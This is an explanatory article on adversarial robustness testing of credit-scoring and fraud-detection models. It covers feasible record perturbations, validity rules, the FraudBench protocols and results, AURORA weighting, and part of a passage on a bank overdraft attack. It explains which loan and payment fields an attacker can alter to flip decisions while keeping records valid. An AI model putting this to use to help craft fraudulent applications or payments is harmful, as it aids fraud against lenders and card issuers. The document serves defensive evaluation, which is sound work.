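# Testing credit and fraud models with attacks that respect the rules of real records

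## Loan and transaction records, and what an attacker can change

Credit scoring estimates from an applicant's data how likely they are to repay a loan. Fraud detection sorts payments into legitimate and fraudulent ones. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites global card-fraud losses of $33.41 billion for 2024. Lenders and card issuers leave much of both jobs to machine-learning models, since nobody could check every transaction by hand. The models take tables as input. Each row, or record, is one loan application or card payment, and each column is a field with its own meaning.

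Some of the people behind those records have a reason to influence what they contain. An applicant may overstate an income, and a thief may choose which purchase to attempt. Adversarial testing looks for altered records that would lead a model to the wrong decision, before a real attacker finds them. Its methods come from image recognition, where almost any slight change to the pixels gives another possible picture. A slight change to a row of numbers in a table, however, often gives a record that contradicts itself, or one that only a credit bureau (a company that collects borrowers' repayment histories) could have written.

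### From a record to a decision

The application below is invented. Its fields follow those of LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender whose published loan data much of the research uses.

| Field | Value | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $12,000 | Applicant |
| Term | 36 months | Applicant |
| Purpose | Debt consolidation | Applicant |
| Annual income | $60,000 | Applicant |
| Open credit accounts | 10 | Credit bureau |
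| Total credit accounts, open and closed | 24 | Credit bureau |
| Interest rate | 12% a year | Lender |
| Monthly instalment | $398.57 | Computed from amount, rate and term |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 18% | Computed from monthly debts ($900) and monthly income ($5,000) |

A model works on numbers, so software first converts each loan record into a row of numbers. One-hot encoding replaces a category with a block of columns, one for each possible value, and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. If debt consolidation is the first of three possible loan purposes, it becomes (1, 0, 0). Scaling brings the numeric columns to comparable sizes. Min-max scaling maps the smallest value in the data to 0 and the largest to 1, while standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues,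 2026) describes 396,030 LendingClub loans, with amounts from $500 to $40,000. Min-max scaling over that range turns $12,000 into 11,500/39,500, or about 0.29.

The model uses this row to compute a score between 0 and 1, which here is an estimated probability of default. The lender then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the applicant scores 0.53, the lender refuses the loan.

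### Adversarial examples and the distance budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model gives a wrong output. For the refused applicant, it would be an altered application that scores below 0.5. The standard ways of finding one follow the model's gradient, which gives, for each column, how fast the model's error grows or shrinks as that column moves. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and shifts every column by the same small amount, *ε*, in whichever direction makes the error grow. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and after each one pulls the row back if it has strayed too far from where it began:

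$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^{(t)}), y)\right)\right)$$

Here *x*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the row after *t* steps, *f* the model, *y* the correct label, *ℓ* the measure of error and *α* the step size. Π clips the row to within *ε* of the original. Niewzwaag and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps of 0.01 with *ε* at 0.1, so a column that moved in the same direction at every step would change by 0.4 if clipping did not limit the change to 0.1.

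FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which need access to the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to query it to find a change that crosses the decision threshold. Testers also need black-box attacks for boosted decision trees such as XGBoost, which are common in fraud detection, because these models have no gradient to follow.

The limit *ε* is the perturbation budget. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) explains why this limit makes sense for images. A small enough change is imperceptible, people would still label the image the same way, and the image doesn't turn into noise.

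It is hard to say what "imperceptible" would mean for a payment. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a $200 transaction sent from an Android phone. Nobody can say whether a change to $201 is imperceptible, and a switch from Android to iPhone has no numerical size to judge. A bank should instead worry about a perceptible change, such as from $200 to $2,000, that still gets past the detector.

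How much an attacker can change a record also depends on how the features are scaled. Incomes in the LendingClub subset run from 0 to $8,706,582. Under min-max scaling over this range, a budget of 0.1 lets an attacker add $870,658 to an income but only $3,950 to a loan amount. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling, so their range may be narrower. Under standardisation, with a standard deviation of about $61,638, the same budget allows an income change of about $6,164. A preprocessing choice made for reasons unrelated to attacks can therefore change the attacker's income allowance about 140-fold.

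One reason to keep some limit on distance is that a strange-looking application may not get past a human reviewer. Simonetto and colleagues keep a distance limit in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* partly for this reason. The limit is then a proxy for a reviewer's suspicion, but they concede that nobody had tested the rival measures of imperceptibility against human judgement. Kireev and colleagues would rather limit what the changes cost the attacker.

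### Who writes each field

Neither kind of budget determines which fields an attacker can change. The right-hand column of the table above is the best guide to that. Zeng and colleagues note that a borrower can influence the loan amount, income, purpose and term, but cannot edit the bureau's records or the platform's internal features. For payments and accounts, *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) gives merchant categories, device data and transaction frequencies as examples of fields attackers can often manipulate, and date of birth and account age as examples of fields they cannot.

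A mutable feature is a field the attacker can change, and an immutable feature is one the attacker cannot change, either because it is fixed by nature or because someone else writes it. A mutable feature is also a costly feature if changing it takes money, effort or risk. Restating the purpose of the loan takes none of these, but stretching the term to 60 months means paying interest for longer, and a check of payslips may expose an inflated income.

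Derived features, such as the instalment and the debt-to-income ratio, fit neither label. The applicant cannot enter an instalment directly but can lower it by asking for a smaller loan. At $10,000, it falls to $332.14. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) observe in *TabularBench* that the applicant may not know these fields exist, because the lender adds them after receiving the form.

Testers can easily mislabel a derived field, either as immutable or as freely changeable. Suppose a tester marks the instalment immutable and holds it at $398.57 with the interest rate fixed. If the lender offers only 36 and 60 months, the only possible loans are the original and one of about $17,918 over 60 months, so the tester has unintentionally almost frozen the loan amount. Niewzwaag and colleagues include the debt-to-income ratio among the fields that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, along with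 income, revolving balance, revolving utilisation, purpose and postcode. An attack that can set the ratio freely can lower it without changing the income or the debts. In the invented application, raising the income to $72,000 while debts stay at $900 a month makes 15% the only consistent ratio.

Whether an applicant can change her revolving balance, which is what she owes on credit cards and similar accounts, depends partly on how much time she has. The balance reaches the lender through a credit bureau, so a tester following Zeng and colleagues' rule would freeze it. That is right for an applicant filling in a form tonight, but with three months and some savings she could pay down a card and let the bureau report the lower balance. Account age also changes with time, though it can only increase, and no faster than real time. Which fields can be changed also depends on the attacker, since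 a dishonest employee of the lender may be able to reach fields that no applicant can. A test that treats a field as immutable therefore needs to state for which attacker and over what period. Both belong to the threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can change, can spend and wants.

In code, the labels become a mutability mask, a list with a 1 or 0 for each column. The program multiplies every step of the attack by this mask, so columns marked 0 do not change. The mask has to match the encoding, so Zeng and colleagues assign it to the original fields and then copy each field's value to its encoded columns. The columns for "purpose", for example, are then either all changeable or all fixed. A mask cannot specify that a value must not decrease. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues,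 2021) introduces a constraint language that can express this rule with a formula requiring a field's new value to be at least as large as its original value.

### Rules for a valid record

A domain constraint is a rule that every valid record must satisfy. Some constraints apply to a single field. For example, the number of accounts must be a whole number (type), the loan amount must be positive (range), and a one-hot block must contain exactly one 1 (category). Gradient attacks easily break the category rule because they change every column slightly. They can produce a payment card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, an example given by Zeng and colleagues.

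Black-box attacks from image research also distort tabular records. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) tests HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's final decisions, on a table with a State column. Without constraints, the attacked records had a very different distribution of states from the originals. A constrained version kept the records consistent with the table's logic, and the extra step added little running time.

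Other constraints tie fields together. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, call these relation constraints, as opposed to the structure constraints on single fields. For their LendingClub table, Simonetto and colleagues wrote down 94 range limits, 19 immutable columns (those under the lender's control) and ten relations. One of the ten is the formula for the instalment:

$$I = \frac{L\, r\,(1+r)^{T}}{(1+r)^{T}-1}$$

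A loan *L* of $12,000 with a monthly rate *r* of 0.01 and a term *T* of 36 months has an instalment *I* of $398.57. The lender computes *I* from *L*, *r* and *T*, so the four values satisfy an arithmetic identity, apart from rounding.

The number of open accounts logically cannot exceed the total number of accounts, because the total includes every open account. A record with 25 open accounts and 24 total accounts is therefore contradictory for any applicant.

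The rule that a borrower's debt-to-income ratio stays under 100% is a plausibility rule, a generalisation about borrowers. An attack can enforce it as easily as the rule on open accounts, since both are inequalities in code, but neither arithmetic nor the definitions of the terms prevent a person's debt payments from exceeding her income. The LendingClub subset contains at least one record that breaks the rule. Niewzwaag and colleagues report a maximum debt-to-income ratio of 9999, in a column where three quarters of the values are at or below 22.98. Revolving utilisation, the share of a borrower's credit limit in use, goes up to 892.30%, and the lowest annual income is zero.

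Such values can be data errors, placeholders or genuine exceptions. A slipped decimal point is a data error. A placeholder is a number that software stores when it has no proper value. The 9999 looks like one, particularly as the ratio is undefined for someone with no income. Genuine exceptions also occur. A bank that cuts a customer's credit limit after she has run up a balance can leave her utilisation far above 100%, and a retired person living on savings may truthfully report an income of zero. Summary statistics can't show which cause applies, so someone has to look at the rows. A tester should correct an error and treat a placeholder as a missing value, but should keep a genuine exception and drop the rule it breaks. Filtering out the odd values would make the rule true of the filtered table, but the next applicant with no income could still break it.

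A false rule also distorts the test. Simonetto and colleagues assume in their 2021 framework that every real record satisfies all the constraints. If a rule is false, some real applications break it before the attack begins. *TabularBench*, also by Simonetto and colleagues, counts an attack that ends in an invalid record as a failure, which raises robust accuracy, the share of records still classified correctly after the attack. An overly strict rule can therefore make a model look safer than it is. A rule that is too loose can make a model look less safe, because impossible records can count as successful attacks. The 2021 framework takes each field's range from the extremes in the training data. This is a reasonable default, but if the highest debt-to-income ratio is a stray 9999, the range will allow a ratio of 5000.

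Testers should first run each rule on unattacked records and count the failures. If an identity or a logical rule fails, either the data are wrong or the tester has miscoded the rule, for example by using a yearly rate where the formula takes a monthly one. If a plausibility rule fails on records that turn out to be genuine, the rule is false about borrowers. Ben-Tov and colleagues define completeness as the extent to which genuine records satisfy a set of rules, and soundness as the extent to which impossible records violate it. They prefer to learn rules that tolerate a few violations, because real tables contain malformed and anomalous rows.

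Even so, one good reason to keep the debt-below-income rule in a test is that the lender's own software may enforce it. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues imagine a monitoring system that quarantines and rejects any input that breaks a constraint. If an application portal rejects every debt-to-income ratio above 100%, an attacker cannot exceed that figure, whether or not real borrowers do.

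### The constrained attack problem

All of this fits into one statement. Let *x* be the original record and *F*(*x*) the decision on it. Let Ω be the set of domain constraints and *M* the set of immutable fields. The attacker looks for a record *x′* such that

$$F(x') \neq F(x), \qquad d(x, x') \le \epsilon, \qquad x' \models \Omega, \qquad x'_j = x_j \ \text{ for every } j \in M$$

The first condition requires the decision to change. The second keeps the record within budget, where *d* may be a distance or, as Kireev and colleagues propose, a cost. The third requires *x′* to satisfy every constraint, and the fourth requires the immutable fields to stay unchanged. A record that meets the third and fourth conditions is feasible, and a feasible record that also changes the decision is a feasible flip. Derived fields are not in *M*, and under the constraints in Ω they change whenever their inputs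 change.

Suppose that each of three edits would bring the refused applicant's score below 0.5 within the budget. Cutting only the instalment, to $300, breaks the instalment formula. Cutting the open accounts from ten to four gives a valid record, but this applicant can't make that change by tonight. Asking for $10,000, with the instalment recomputed to $332.14, gives a valid record and is a change the applicant can make in time.

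Papers differ on one detail of the first condition. Many write it with the true label *y*, so the attack must make the model wrong. This seldom matters for pictures, because a slight change does not turn a cat into a dog. But a loan applicant who really pays off her debts has become a better risk, and a model that now approves her has made no mistake. Kireev and colleagues deliberately do not require the true label to stay the same. They consider an attack a valid threat as long as it is feasible, within budget and successful. That seems right for card fraud, where a stolen payment remains stolen whatever its amount. In credit scoring, the same edit to the same field may be a lie or a real improvement, and the four conditions do not distinguish between them.

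## One attack under three sets of rules: the FraudBench experiment

Suppose a borrower asks for $10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year, so her monthly instalment is $332.14. She has opened 12 credit accounts, and all 12 are still open. The lender's model scores her slightly above the refusal threshold. A tester runs a gradient attack on her record, and the right-hand column below shows the record after one large step.

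| Field | Before | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Monthly instalment | $332.14 | $300.00 |
| Term is 36 months | 1 | 0.6 |
| Term is 60 months | 0 | 0.4 |
| Open credit accounts | 12 | 12.4 |
| Total credit accounts | 12 | 11.5 |

Even if the new score is low enough for approval, the lender could never receive this application. A loan of $11,000 on the original terms costs $365.36 a month, so the instalment is $65.36 too low. The term blends two contracts, and the borrower has more open accounts than total accounts.

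The instalment is wrong because a gradient treats the columns as independent. Its entry for the loan amount *L* is a partial derivative, the effect on the model's error *ℓ* of changing *L* while the instalment *I* and every other column stay fixed. The borrower can't make that change, because each extra dollar of loan adds about 3.3 cents to her instalment. The effect of a change she can make is

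$$\frac{d\ell}{dL} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial L} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{dI}{dL}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dL} = \frac{r(1+r)^{T}}{(1+r)^{T}-1} \approx 0.0332$$

PGD uses the two partial derivatives separately instead of computing this sum. If a larger loan and a smaller instalment each move the score in the attacker's favour, it changes both columns at once. The errors in the account counts have the same cause. The fractional term appears because PGD also treats every column as continuous.

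Checking the fields one at a time would not catch most of this, because the combination of values makes the record impossible. An $11,000 loan, a $300 instalment and about 12 accounts are each ordinary on their own. The repair step in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* has this limitation, since it clamps each field to its own valid range and locks the immutable categories.

### Counting, filtering and repairing

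Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much a test result depends on what the tester does with such records. They ran the same attack on the same trained model under three protocols, one of which has two versions.

Protocol A is unconstrained, so the attack may produce any record within the distance budget, and the model's score on that record counts even if the record could not exist. Protocol B takes the finished output of A and discards every record that fails a validity check. B would discard the worked record, which would count under A if it changed the decision.

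Protocol C applies the rules while the attack is running. In version C1, the program repairs the record after every step, and the next step starts from the repaired record. Version C2 adds a mutability mask *m*:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{G}}\left(\mathrm{Proj}_{\epsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + m \odot \Delta^{(t)},\, x\right)\right)$$

Δ is the step that the attack proposes, which the mask confines to the mutable columns. (In C1, every entry of *m* is 1.) Proj applies the distance budget, and Π repairs the broken rules. For a block of category columns *z*, the repair keeps the largest entry:

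$$\Pi(z)_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_j \text{ is the largest entry} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This turns the worked record's (0.6, 0.4) into (1, 0), which is a term of 36 months. The instalment repair then replaces the $300 with $365.36, the instalment that the formula gives for $11,000 over 36 months. This repair has to come second because the formula needs a definite term.

FraudBench uses different repairs for each dataset. On loans, C1 mainly enforces the instalment formula, and on payments it restores the categories. Neither repair changes the account counts, so under C1 the example record would still have 12.4 open accounts but only 11.5 accounts in total, and would fail the final check. The C2 mask prevents this by freezing the credit bureau's fields, which keeps both counts at 12.

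### The setup

The benchmark uses four public datasets. LCLD is the version of the LendingClub table used in studies of constrained attacks, with 1,340,968 loans, 20% of which ended in default. IEEE-CIS holds 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Sparkov has 1,296,675 simulated card payments with 0.6% fraud, and CCFD has 284,807 real ones with 0.17%. A statistical transformation hides the meaning of most CCFD columns, so nobody can write meaningful validity rules for them. Zeng and colleagues use CCFD as a control because filtering should not affect its results, and they found no effect.

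The FraudBench experiment tested a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from those two models and a logistic regression. The main attack is CAPGD, a form of PGD with an adaptive step size, which Simonetto and colleagues designed for tables with rules. Here it takes ten steps and may change each column by up to 0.1, which means 0.1 standard deviations for numeric columns. The counts below are averages over three random seeds.

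Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, because a model that cleared every Sparkov payment would be right 99.4% of the time. The benchmark therefore reports PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged records that are bad, recall is the share of bad records that the model flags, and the area summarises the trade-off between them over all thresholds. A random ranking scores about the share of bad records in the data, which is 0.20 on LCLD and 0.006 on Sparkov.

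The table gives the number of feasible flips for the undefended neural network, with PR-AUC in brackets.

| Protocol | LCLD | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – (0.308) | – (0.433) | – (0.626) |
| A: unconstrained | 3.7 (0.105) | 0 (0.075) | 0 (0.005) |
| B: filtered afterwards | 3.7 (0.306) | 0 (0.433) | 0 (0.626) |
| C1: repair at each step | 2,071.0 (0.105) | 93.7 (0.079) | 17.0 (0.440) |
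| C2: repair and mask | 2,832.3 (0.105) | 4.3 (0.412) | 13.0 (0.501) |

### Why filtering finds so little

The filtered result on LCLD could mislead a lender into thinking that almost nobody could fool the model. With repair and a mask, the same budget gave 2,832.3 feasible flips against the same network. Filtering measures how often an attack designed without the rules happens to satisfy them, which on LCLD was about one record in a thousand. That rate is a poor guide to what a borrower who fills in a valid form could achieve.

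Zeng and colleagues also report a filtered success rate, the share of flips that are valid:

$$\mathrm{FSR} = \frac{\#\{\text{flipped and feasible}\}}{\#\{\text{flipped}\}}$$

On LCLD, the share of flips that are valid is 0.001 under A, 0.732 under C1 and 1.000 under C2. Dividing the 2,071.0 valid flips under C1 by 0.732 gives about 2,829 flips in total, almost exactly the number under C2. So the two versions of the attack changed about the same number of decisions but differed in how many of the altered records could exist. A high valid share doesn't mean the attack produced many flips, though. On IEEE-CIS the share is also 1.000 under C2, but the attack produced only 4.3 flips.

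The 3.7 comes from running CAPGD without its constraint handling. As Simonetto and colleagues designed it, CAPGD penalises broken rules and repairs the record at every step. Zeng and colleagues call their version under A and B "unmodified", but they also state that A enforces no constraint during the attack, and the valid share of 0.1% is consistent with that statement. The gap between 3.7 and 2,832.3 is therefore the effect of removing the rules from an attack designed to use them, and a tester who ran CAPGD as designed should not expect a number near 3.7. Simonetto and colleagues tested the attack with only the step-by-step repair removed. One LCLD model, TabNet, then kept 30.4% robust accuracy, against 6.3% with the repair and 67.4% with no attack. That result supports repairing during the attack, but the difference is much smaller than the one Zeng and colleagues report.

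The PR-AUC scores under filtering seem inconsistent with the description of the protocol. If B scored only the surviving records, there would be almost none to score on IEEE-CIS, where the valid share under A is 0.000. Yet B reports 0.433 there, the same as with no attack, and its scores on the other two datasets are within 0.002 of their clean scores. The program probably put the original record back wherever the attacked one failed the check. That would also explain why the valid share on LCLD after filtering is 0.998, when filtering should leave only valid records, provided that 0.2% of the real loans break the rules themselves. If so, the filtered PR-AUC is close to a score on unattacked data.

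The unconstrained score of 0.105 on LCLD has its own peculiarity, since it is about as low as PR-AUC can go. If a share π of the loans default and the model ranks every defaulter below every borrower who repays, the area is

$$1 + \frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

For π = 0.2 this comes to 0.107, and small differences in how software computes the area can account for the remaining gap. So the attack almost completely reversed the ranking under A, C1 and C2, which left PR-AUC too close to its minimum to show any difference between the protocols. The count of feasible flips did differ between them.

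A lender would also not see an inversion that complete, because reliable borrowers do not try to look risky. The attack uses each record's true label and pushes the score away from it, which makes defaulters look safe and reliable borrowers look risky. FraudBench counts flips in either direction, so its count of 2,832.3 may include applicants whom the attack moved from approval to refusal. Simonetto and colleagues avoid this by attacking only records from the class that an attacker would want to leave, such as rejected loans. The FraudBench count is good evidence for comparing the protocols, since they all share the same attack, but it does not estimate how many borrowers could cheat their way to a loan.

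### Why a mask can raise or lower the count

On LCLD, the search found 761 fewer feasible flips without the mask (C1) than with it (C2). A perfect search would have found at least as many without the mask, because any valid record within reach under C2 is also within reach under C1.

The reason is that C1 changes every column but repairs only some of the damage. After a C1 attack on LCLD, 77.6% of the records were valid. The rest broke a rule that the instalment repair does not restore, such as the requirement that open accounts not exceed total accounts. The mask freezes both fields, so the rule still holds if it held before the attack, and the valid share rises to 100%. The attack remained almost as effective because changing the fields that a borrower writes was enough to change the network's decisions. The paper lists the term among the fields that a borrower can influence but describes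 no category repair for LCLD, so something else, which it does not explain, must have kept the two term columns at 0 and 1.

A better search would probably raise even the C2 count. The repair overwrites the instalment, but the next gradient is still computed as if amount and instalment were independent. In the worked record, the attack raised the loan amount and lowered the instalment in the same step. The repair then set the instalment higher than it was at the start, so the step may have made the applicant look worse. An attack that followed the total derivative would account for the effect of the amount on the instalment.

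The mask had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS, where feasible flips fell from 93.7 to 4.3 and PR-AUC climbed back to 0.412, close to the clean 0.433. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the signal there is mostly in fields a payer can't change, such as internal risk features. They also conclude from the contrast with LCLD that a model is exposed to the extent that it relies on fields an attacker can change. This seems right, but the 4.3 depends on the mask, which they describe as conservative. If a fraudster can influence more of those fields than they assumed, the real figure is higher.

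On Sparkov, most of the apparent weakness came from fractional categories, with payments that were partly in one state and partly in another. The dataset's 11 raw fields become 75 columns, most of which encode categories such as the state or the type of purchase. The unconstrained attack cut PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005. With the category repair and no mask, PR-AUC fell only to 0.440.

The category repair makes the payment results look better than they should. Each category column starts at 0 or 1, and the budget lets it move by at most 0.1. The original category therefore stays at 0.9 or above, the others stay at 0.1 or below, and the repair always restores the original. Unless the code differs from the published description, the attack could never change a payment's merchant category, even where the mask allowed it. But what to buy is one of the easiest things for a card thief to vary. To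 cover such choices, a test has to switch the payment fully to each category in turn, without applying the 0.1 limit.

### Trees, ensembles and black-box attacks

All the C results above are for the neural network. For XGBoost, Zeng and colleagues needed a black-box attack, so they used Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. They ran it only under A and B.

The best model depended on the protocol. Under the unconstrained attack on IEEE-CIS, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC at 0.109, ahead of the ensemble (0.063) and XGBoost (0.037). Filtering reversed the order, with XGBoost at 0.548, the ensemble at 0.516 and the network at 0.432. On LCLD, XGBoost led under protocol A with 0.179, and the ensemble led under protocol B with 0.367, compared with 0.360 for XGBoost.

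Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that the protocol can change which model a bank selects. It can, but neither ranking helps much in choosing a model. The A ranking is based largely on impossible records. In the B ranking, the network's scores are again within about 0.003 of its clean scores on LCLD, IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, so B seems to order the models roughly by how well they do when nobody attacks them. A bank needs a ranking under a black-box attack that repairs and masks as it goes, and FraudBench does not include that combination.

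The choice of attack may matter even more than the protocol. On CCFD, Square Attack left XGBoost at 0.774, while HopSkipJump, which Zeng and colleagues ran on the trees as a partial cross-check, brought it down to 0.002. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because HopSkipJump looks for the nearest record that changes the decision instead of working inside a fixed limit, and the paper gives no distances for it. Still, the 0.774 is not good evidence that the trees are safe.

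To save computing time, FraudBench keeps 10% of each dataset and tests on a fifth of that, but the small samples add noise. The CCFD test set has about 5,700 payments, of which about ten are fraudulent, and the network's clean PR-AUC of 0.683 has a standard deviation of 0.189 over the three seeds. The LCLD results vary much less, with standard deviations of 0.003 or less for the network under CAPGD.

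### The defences

Adversarial training adds attacked records, with their correct labels, to a model's training data. On LCLD under C2, it raised the network's PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316. It also raised PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS, from 0.412 to 0.453, and on Sparkov, from 0.501 to 0.577.

Two of those results are suspiciously good. The undefended network scored 0.308 on clean LCLD records and 0.433 on clean IEEE-CIS records, so the defended one did better under attack than the original did in peace. Niewzwaag and colleagues found the same oddity in their LendingClub experiments and offer an explanation. Their attack shifts the mutable fields by a fixed amount, and a model that trains on such records learns to recognise the shift. Their transformer, a larger type of neural network, reached a ROC AUC of 0.980 on FGSM records after training on FGSM, but 0.901 on clean ones. (ROC AUC is another measure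 of ranking, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

The recognisable shift can help a model predict default because only some borrowers' records have it. In Niewzwaag and colleagues' results, recall on repaid loans is the same before and after the gradient attacks, which indicates that the attacks altered only the defaulters' records. A model trained on these records can learn to treat signs of tampering as signs of default. FraudBench's attack moves defaulters and reliable borrowers in opposite directions, so its adversarially trained network may have learned to use the direction of the shift in a similar way. In real loan applications, people who will repay also round up their incomes, so tampering would be a much weaker sign of default.

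The protection also did not carry over to a different kind of change. Niewzwaag and colleagues tried salt-and-pepper noise, which sets some fields to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories. The FGSM-trained transformer scored 0.858, slightly below the 0.864 of a transformer without adversarial training. Mixing several attacks into the training data gave 0.875. The 0.316 on LCLD is therefore evidence only that the network resists the attack it trained on, with the same budget, and a tester should try a different attack before relying on it.

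The other defence, z-score clipping, pulls any numeric value more than three standard deviations from the mean back to that limit. It left the LCLD score at 0.105 and lowered the scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov to 0.367 and 0.326. Clipping failed on loans because the attack changes loan amounts too little to reach the limit. In Niewzwaag and colleagues' data, the average loan is $14,114 with a standard deviation of $8,357, so clipping starts at about $39,200. An attack with a budget of 0.1 can add only $836, which pushes hardly any loans past that limit. The payment scores probably fell because clipping reduced large but genuine values that help to reveal fraud.

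### The budget in dollars

The $836 shows what the distance budget means to a borrower. Given the standard deviations in the same table, the budget also allows a $25 change to the instalment, alongside the $6,164 change to income. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is a stress test in scaled units and leaves out what an attacker would pay.

The limit also applies to each column separately, so an attack can change every mutable field by the full 0.1 at once. This is called an L∞ budget. An L2 budget, which Simonetto and colleagues use, caps the total Euclidean distance, so a large change in one field leaves less for the others. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular data, found that L∞ attacks succeed more often but produce less subtle records. An underwriter might overlook one odd figure but question a form on which every figure has been changed.

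Repair can even push a record over the budget, because the program clips before it repairs and nothing limits the value that the repair writes. If the borrower in the worked example asks for $836 more, the formula raises her instalment by about $27.80, slightly over the $25 that the budget allows. This is harmless here because she never chooses the instalment, so there is no reason to count it separately against the budget. A tester should decide in advance whether derived fields count towards the limit, because a strict check at the end would reject records like hers.

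### Giving invalid records less weight

AURORA, the tool that *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* introduces, reduces the influence of unrealistic records on the result without discarding them. It measures the distance between each attacked record and its original as the Euclidean distance over the scaled numeric columns plus the number of category columns that changed. It then compares the distance with a threshold:

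$$\text{Threshold} = 2C + \sum_{j} \left|\mathrm{median}(X_j)\right|$$

*C* is the number of categorical fields. Each contributes 2 because switching categories changes two columns. The sum runs over the numeric fields. A record below the threshold keeps its full weight. If a record is above the threshold, AURORA adds a penalty for broken categories and shrinks the weight as the distance grows.

The experiment used 1,000 records with four fields to test a boosted-tree model that detects computer network intrusions. HopSkipJump without constraints changed 81.8% of the predictions. The records it produced had a distance of 147.22, above the threshold of 4.03, so they receive a weight of about 0.0014, which reduces the 81.8% to 0.12%. A constrained version, which rounds whole-number fields and keeps one category per block, changed 42.9%, and the weighting did not reduce that figure. A2PM, which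 accounts for the table's structure from the start, changed 89.2%.

Down-weighting has the same weakness as filtering. AURORA summarizes its results as a robustness score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. In the worst case over the unconstrained attacks, the model scored 73, which AURORA labels "robust". Against the constrained attacks and A2PM, it scored 13. Down-weighting rightly removed the impossible records from the evidence, but a tester who had only those records would have mistaken a lack of evidence for safety. The paper warns against this misreading.

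AURORA's constrained attacks also apply the rules only once, after the attack has finished. This repair can undo the change of decision, and some repaired records did end up in a class other than the attack's target. AURORA proposes enforcing validity at every step as future work, and FraudBench does this in C1.

The validity check covers only the one-hot rule for categories. AURORA has no rule that ties one field to another, so it would accept a $300 instalment on an $11,000 loan, or more open accounts than total accounts. The paper leaves such dependencies to later versions. The check also doesn't account for who writes each field. Even a record that breaks the one-hot rule can escape the penalty, which applies only above the distance threshold. In a loan table with five categorical fields, that threshold is at least 10. The worked record changes two category columns and moves its numbers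 slightly, so its distance from the original is little more than 2, and AURORA would count it in full.

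## A bank's overdraft model tested by evolutionary search

FraudBench's attacks on its tree models ignored the validity rules while searching. *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on tree models, built for a bank, that takes such rules into account during the search.

BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, uses a model to handle overdraft requests. When a customer starts a payment larger than her balance, the payment software sends a request to the model, which either approves it or recommends that an employee reject it. The bank later checks whether she repaid in time and labels the record accordingly. For rejected requests, it infers from her later transactions whether she would have repaid.

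Each request has 46 fields from about a dozen sources. The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of 500 decision trees, each up to eight levels deep. The bank trained it on 275,000 past requests, and the model correctly classified 80% of another 125,000.

The real fields are confidential, so the paper illustrates the rules with substitutes of similar complexity. The payment must exceed the balance, since otherwise there is no overdraft. The risk grade must be a whole number from 1 to 10, and the indebtedness rate must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income. The test allows changes to 16 fields and holds 30 fixed. The fixed fields include the risk grade, which the bank assigns, and any field that aggregates data over time.

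### Standard attacks produced no valid records

Ghamizi and colleagues began with three existing attacks, which they ran on test requests that the forest had classified correctly.

| Attack | Decisions changed | Decisions changed by a valid record | Average distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 74.86% | 0% | 10.64 |
| PGD | 17.30% | 0% | 0.10 |
| CW2 | 80.00% | 0% | 0.37 |

The Papernot attack works through a decision tree and alters the fields the tree tests until its output changes. The researchers repeated this tree by tree until the forest's decision changed. CW2 looks for the smallest change that alters a decision. Both CW2 and PGD need gradients, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the forest and attacked the network instead.

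The paper doesn't report which rules the records violated. An exact formula, such as the one for the indebtedness rate, is a likely cause, for the same reason that gradient attacks break the instalment formula on loans. PGD changed its records very little and still produced no valid ones.

Adding the rules to the Papernot attack did not help much. The modified version did not change immutable fields, checked each field's range and updated dependent fields. It changed the decision on 25.85% of 4,000 rejected requests and satisfied the rules on 0.20%, or eight requests, but never did both on the same request.

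Another existing method turns the trees into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for a record that satisfies them. The validity rules can go into the same formulas, so in principle the method solves the whole problem, but it found no valid record in 20 hours on a public credit dataset with half as many fields and simpler rules.

### How CoEvA2 works

A decision tree sorts records using comparisons, such as whether the indebtedness rate is below 19%. Lowering the rate from 25% to 24% doesn't change the result of that comparison, but crossing 19% can make the score jump. The gradient of a forest of such trees is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so an attack can't use it to choose which way to change a record.

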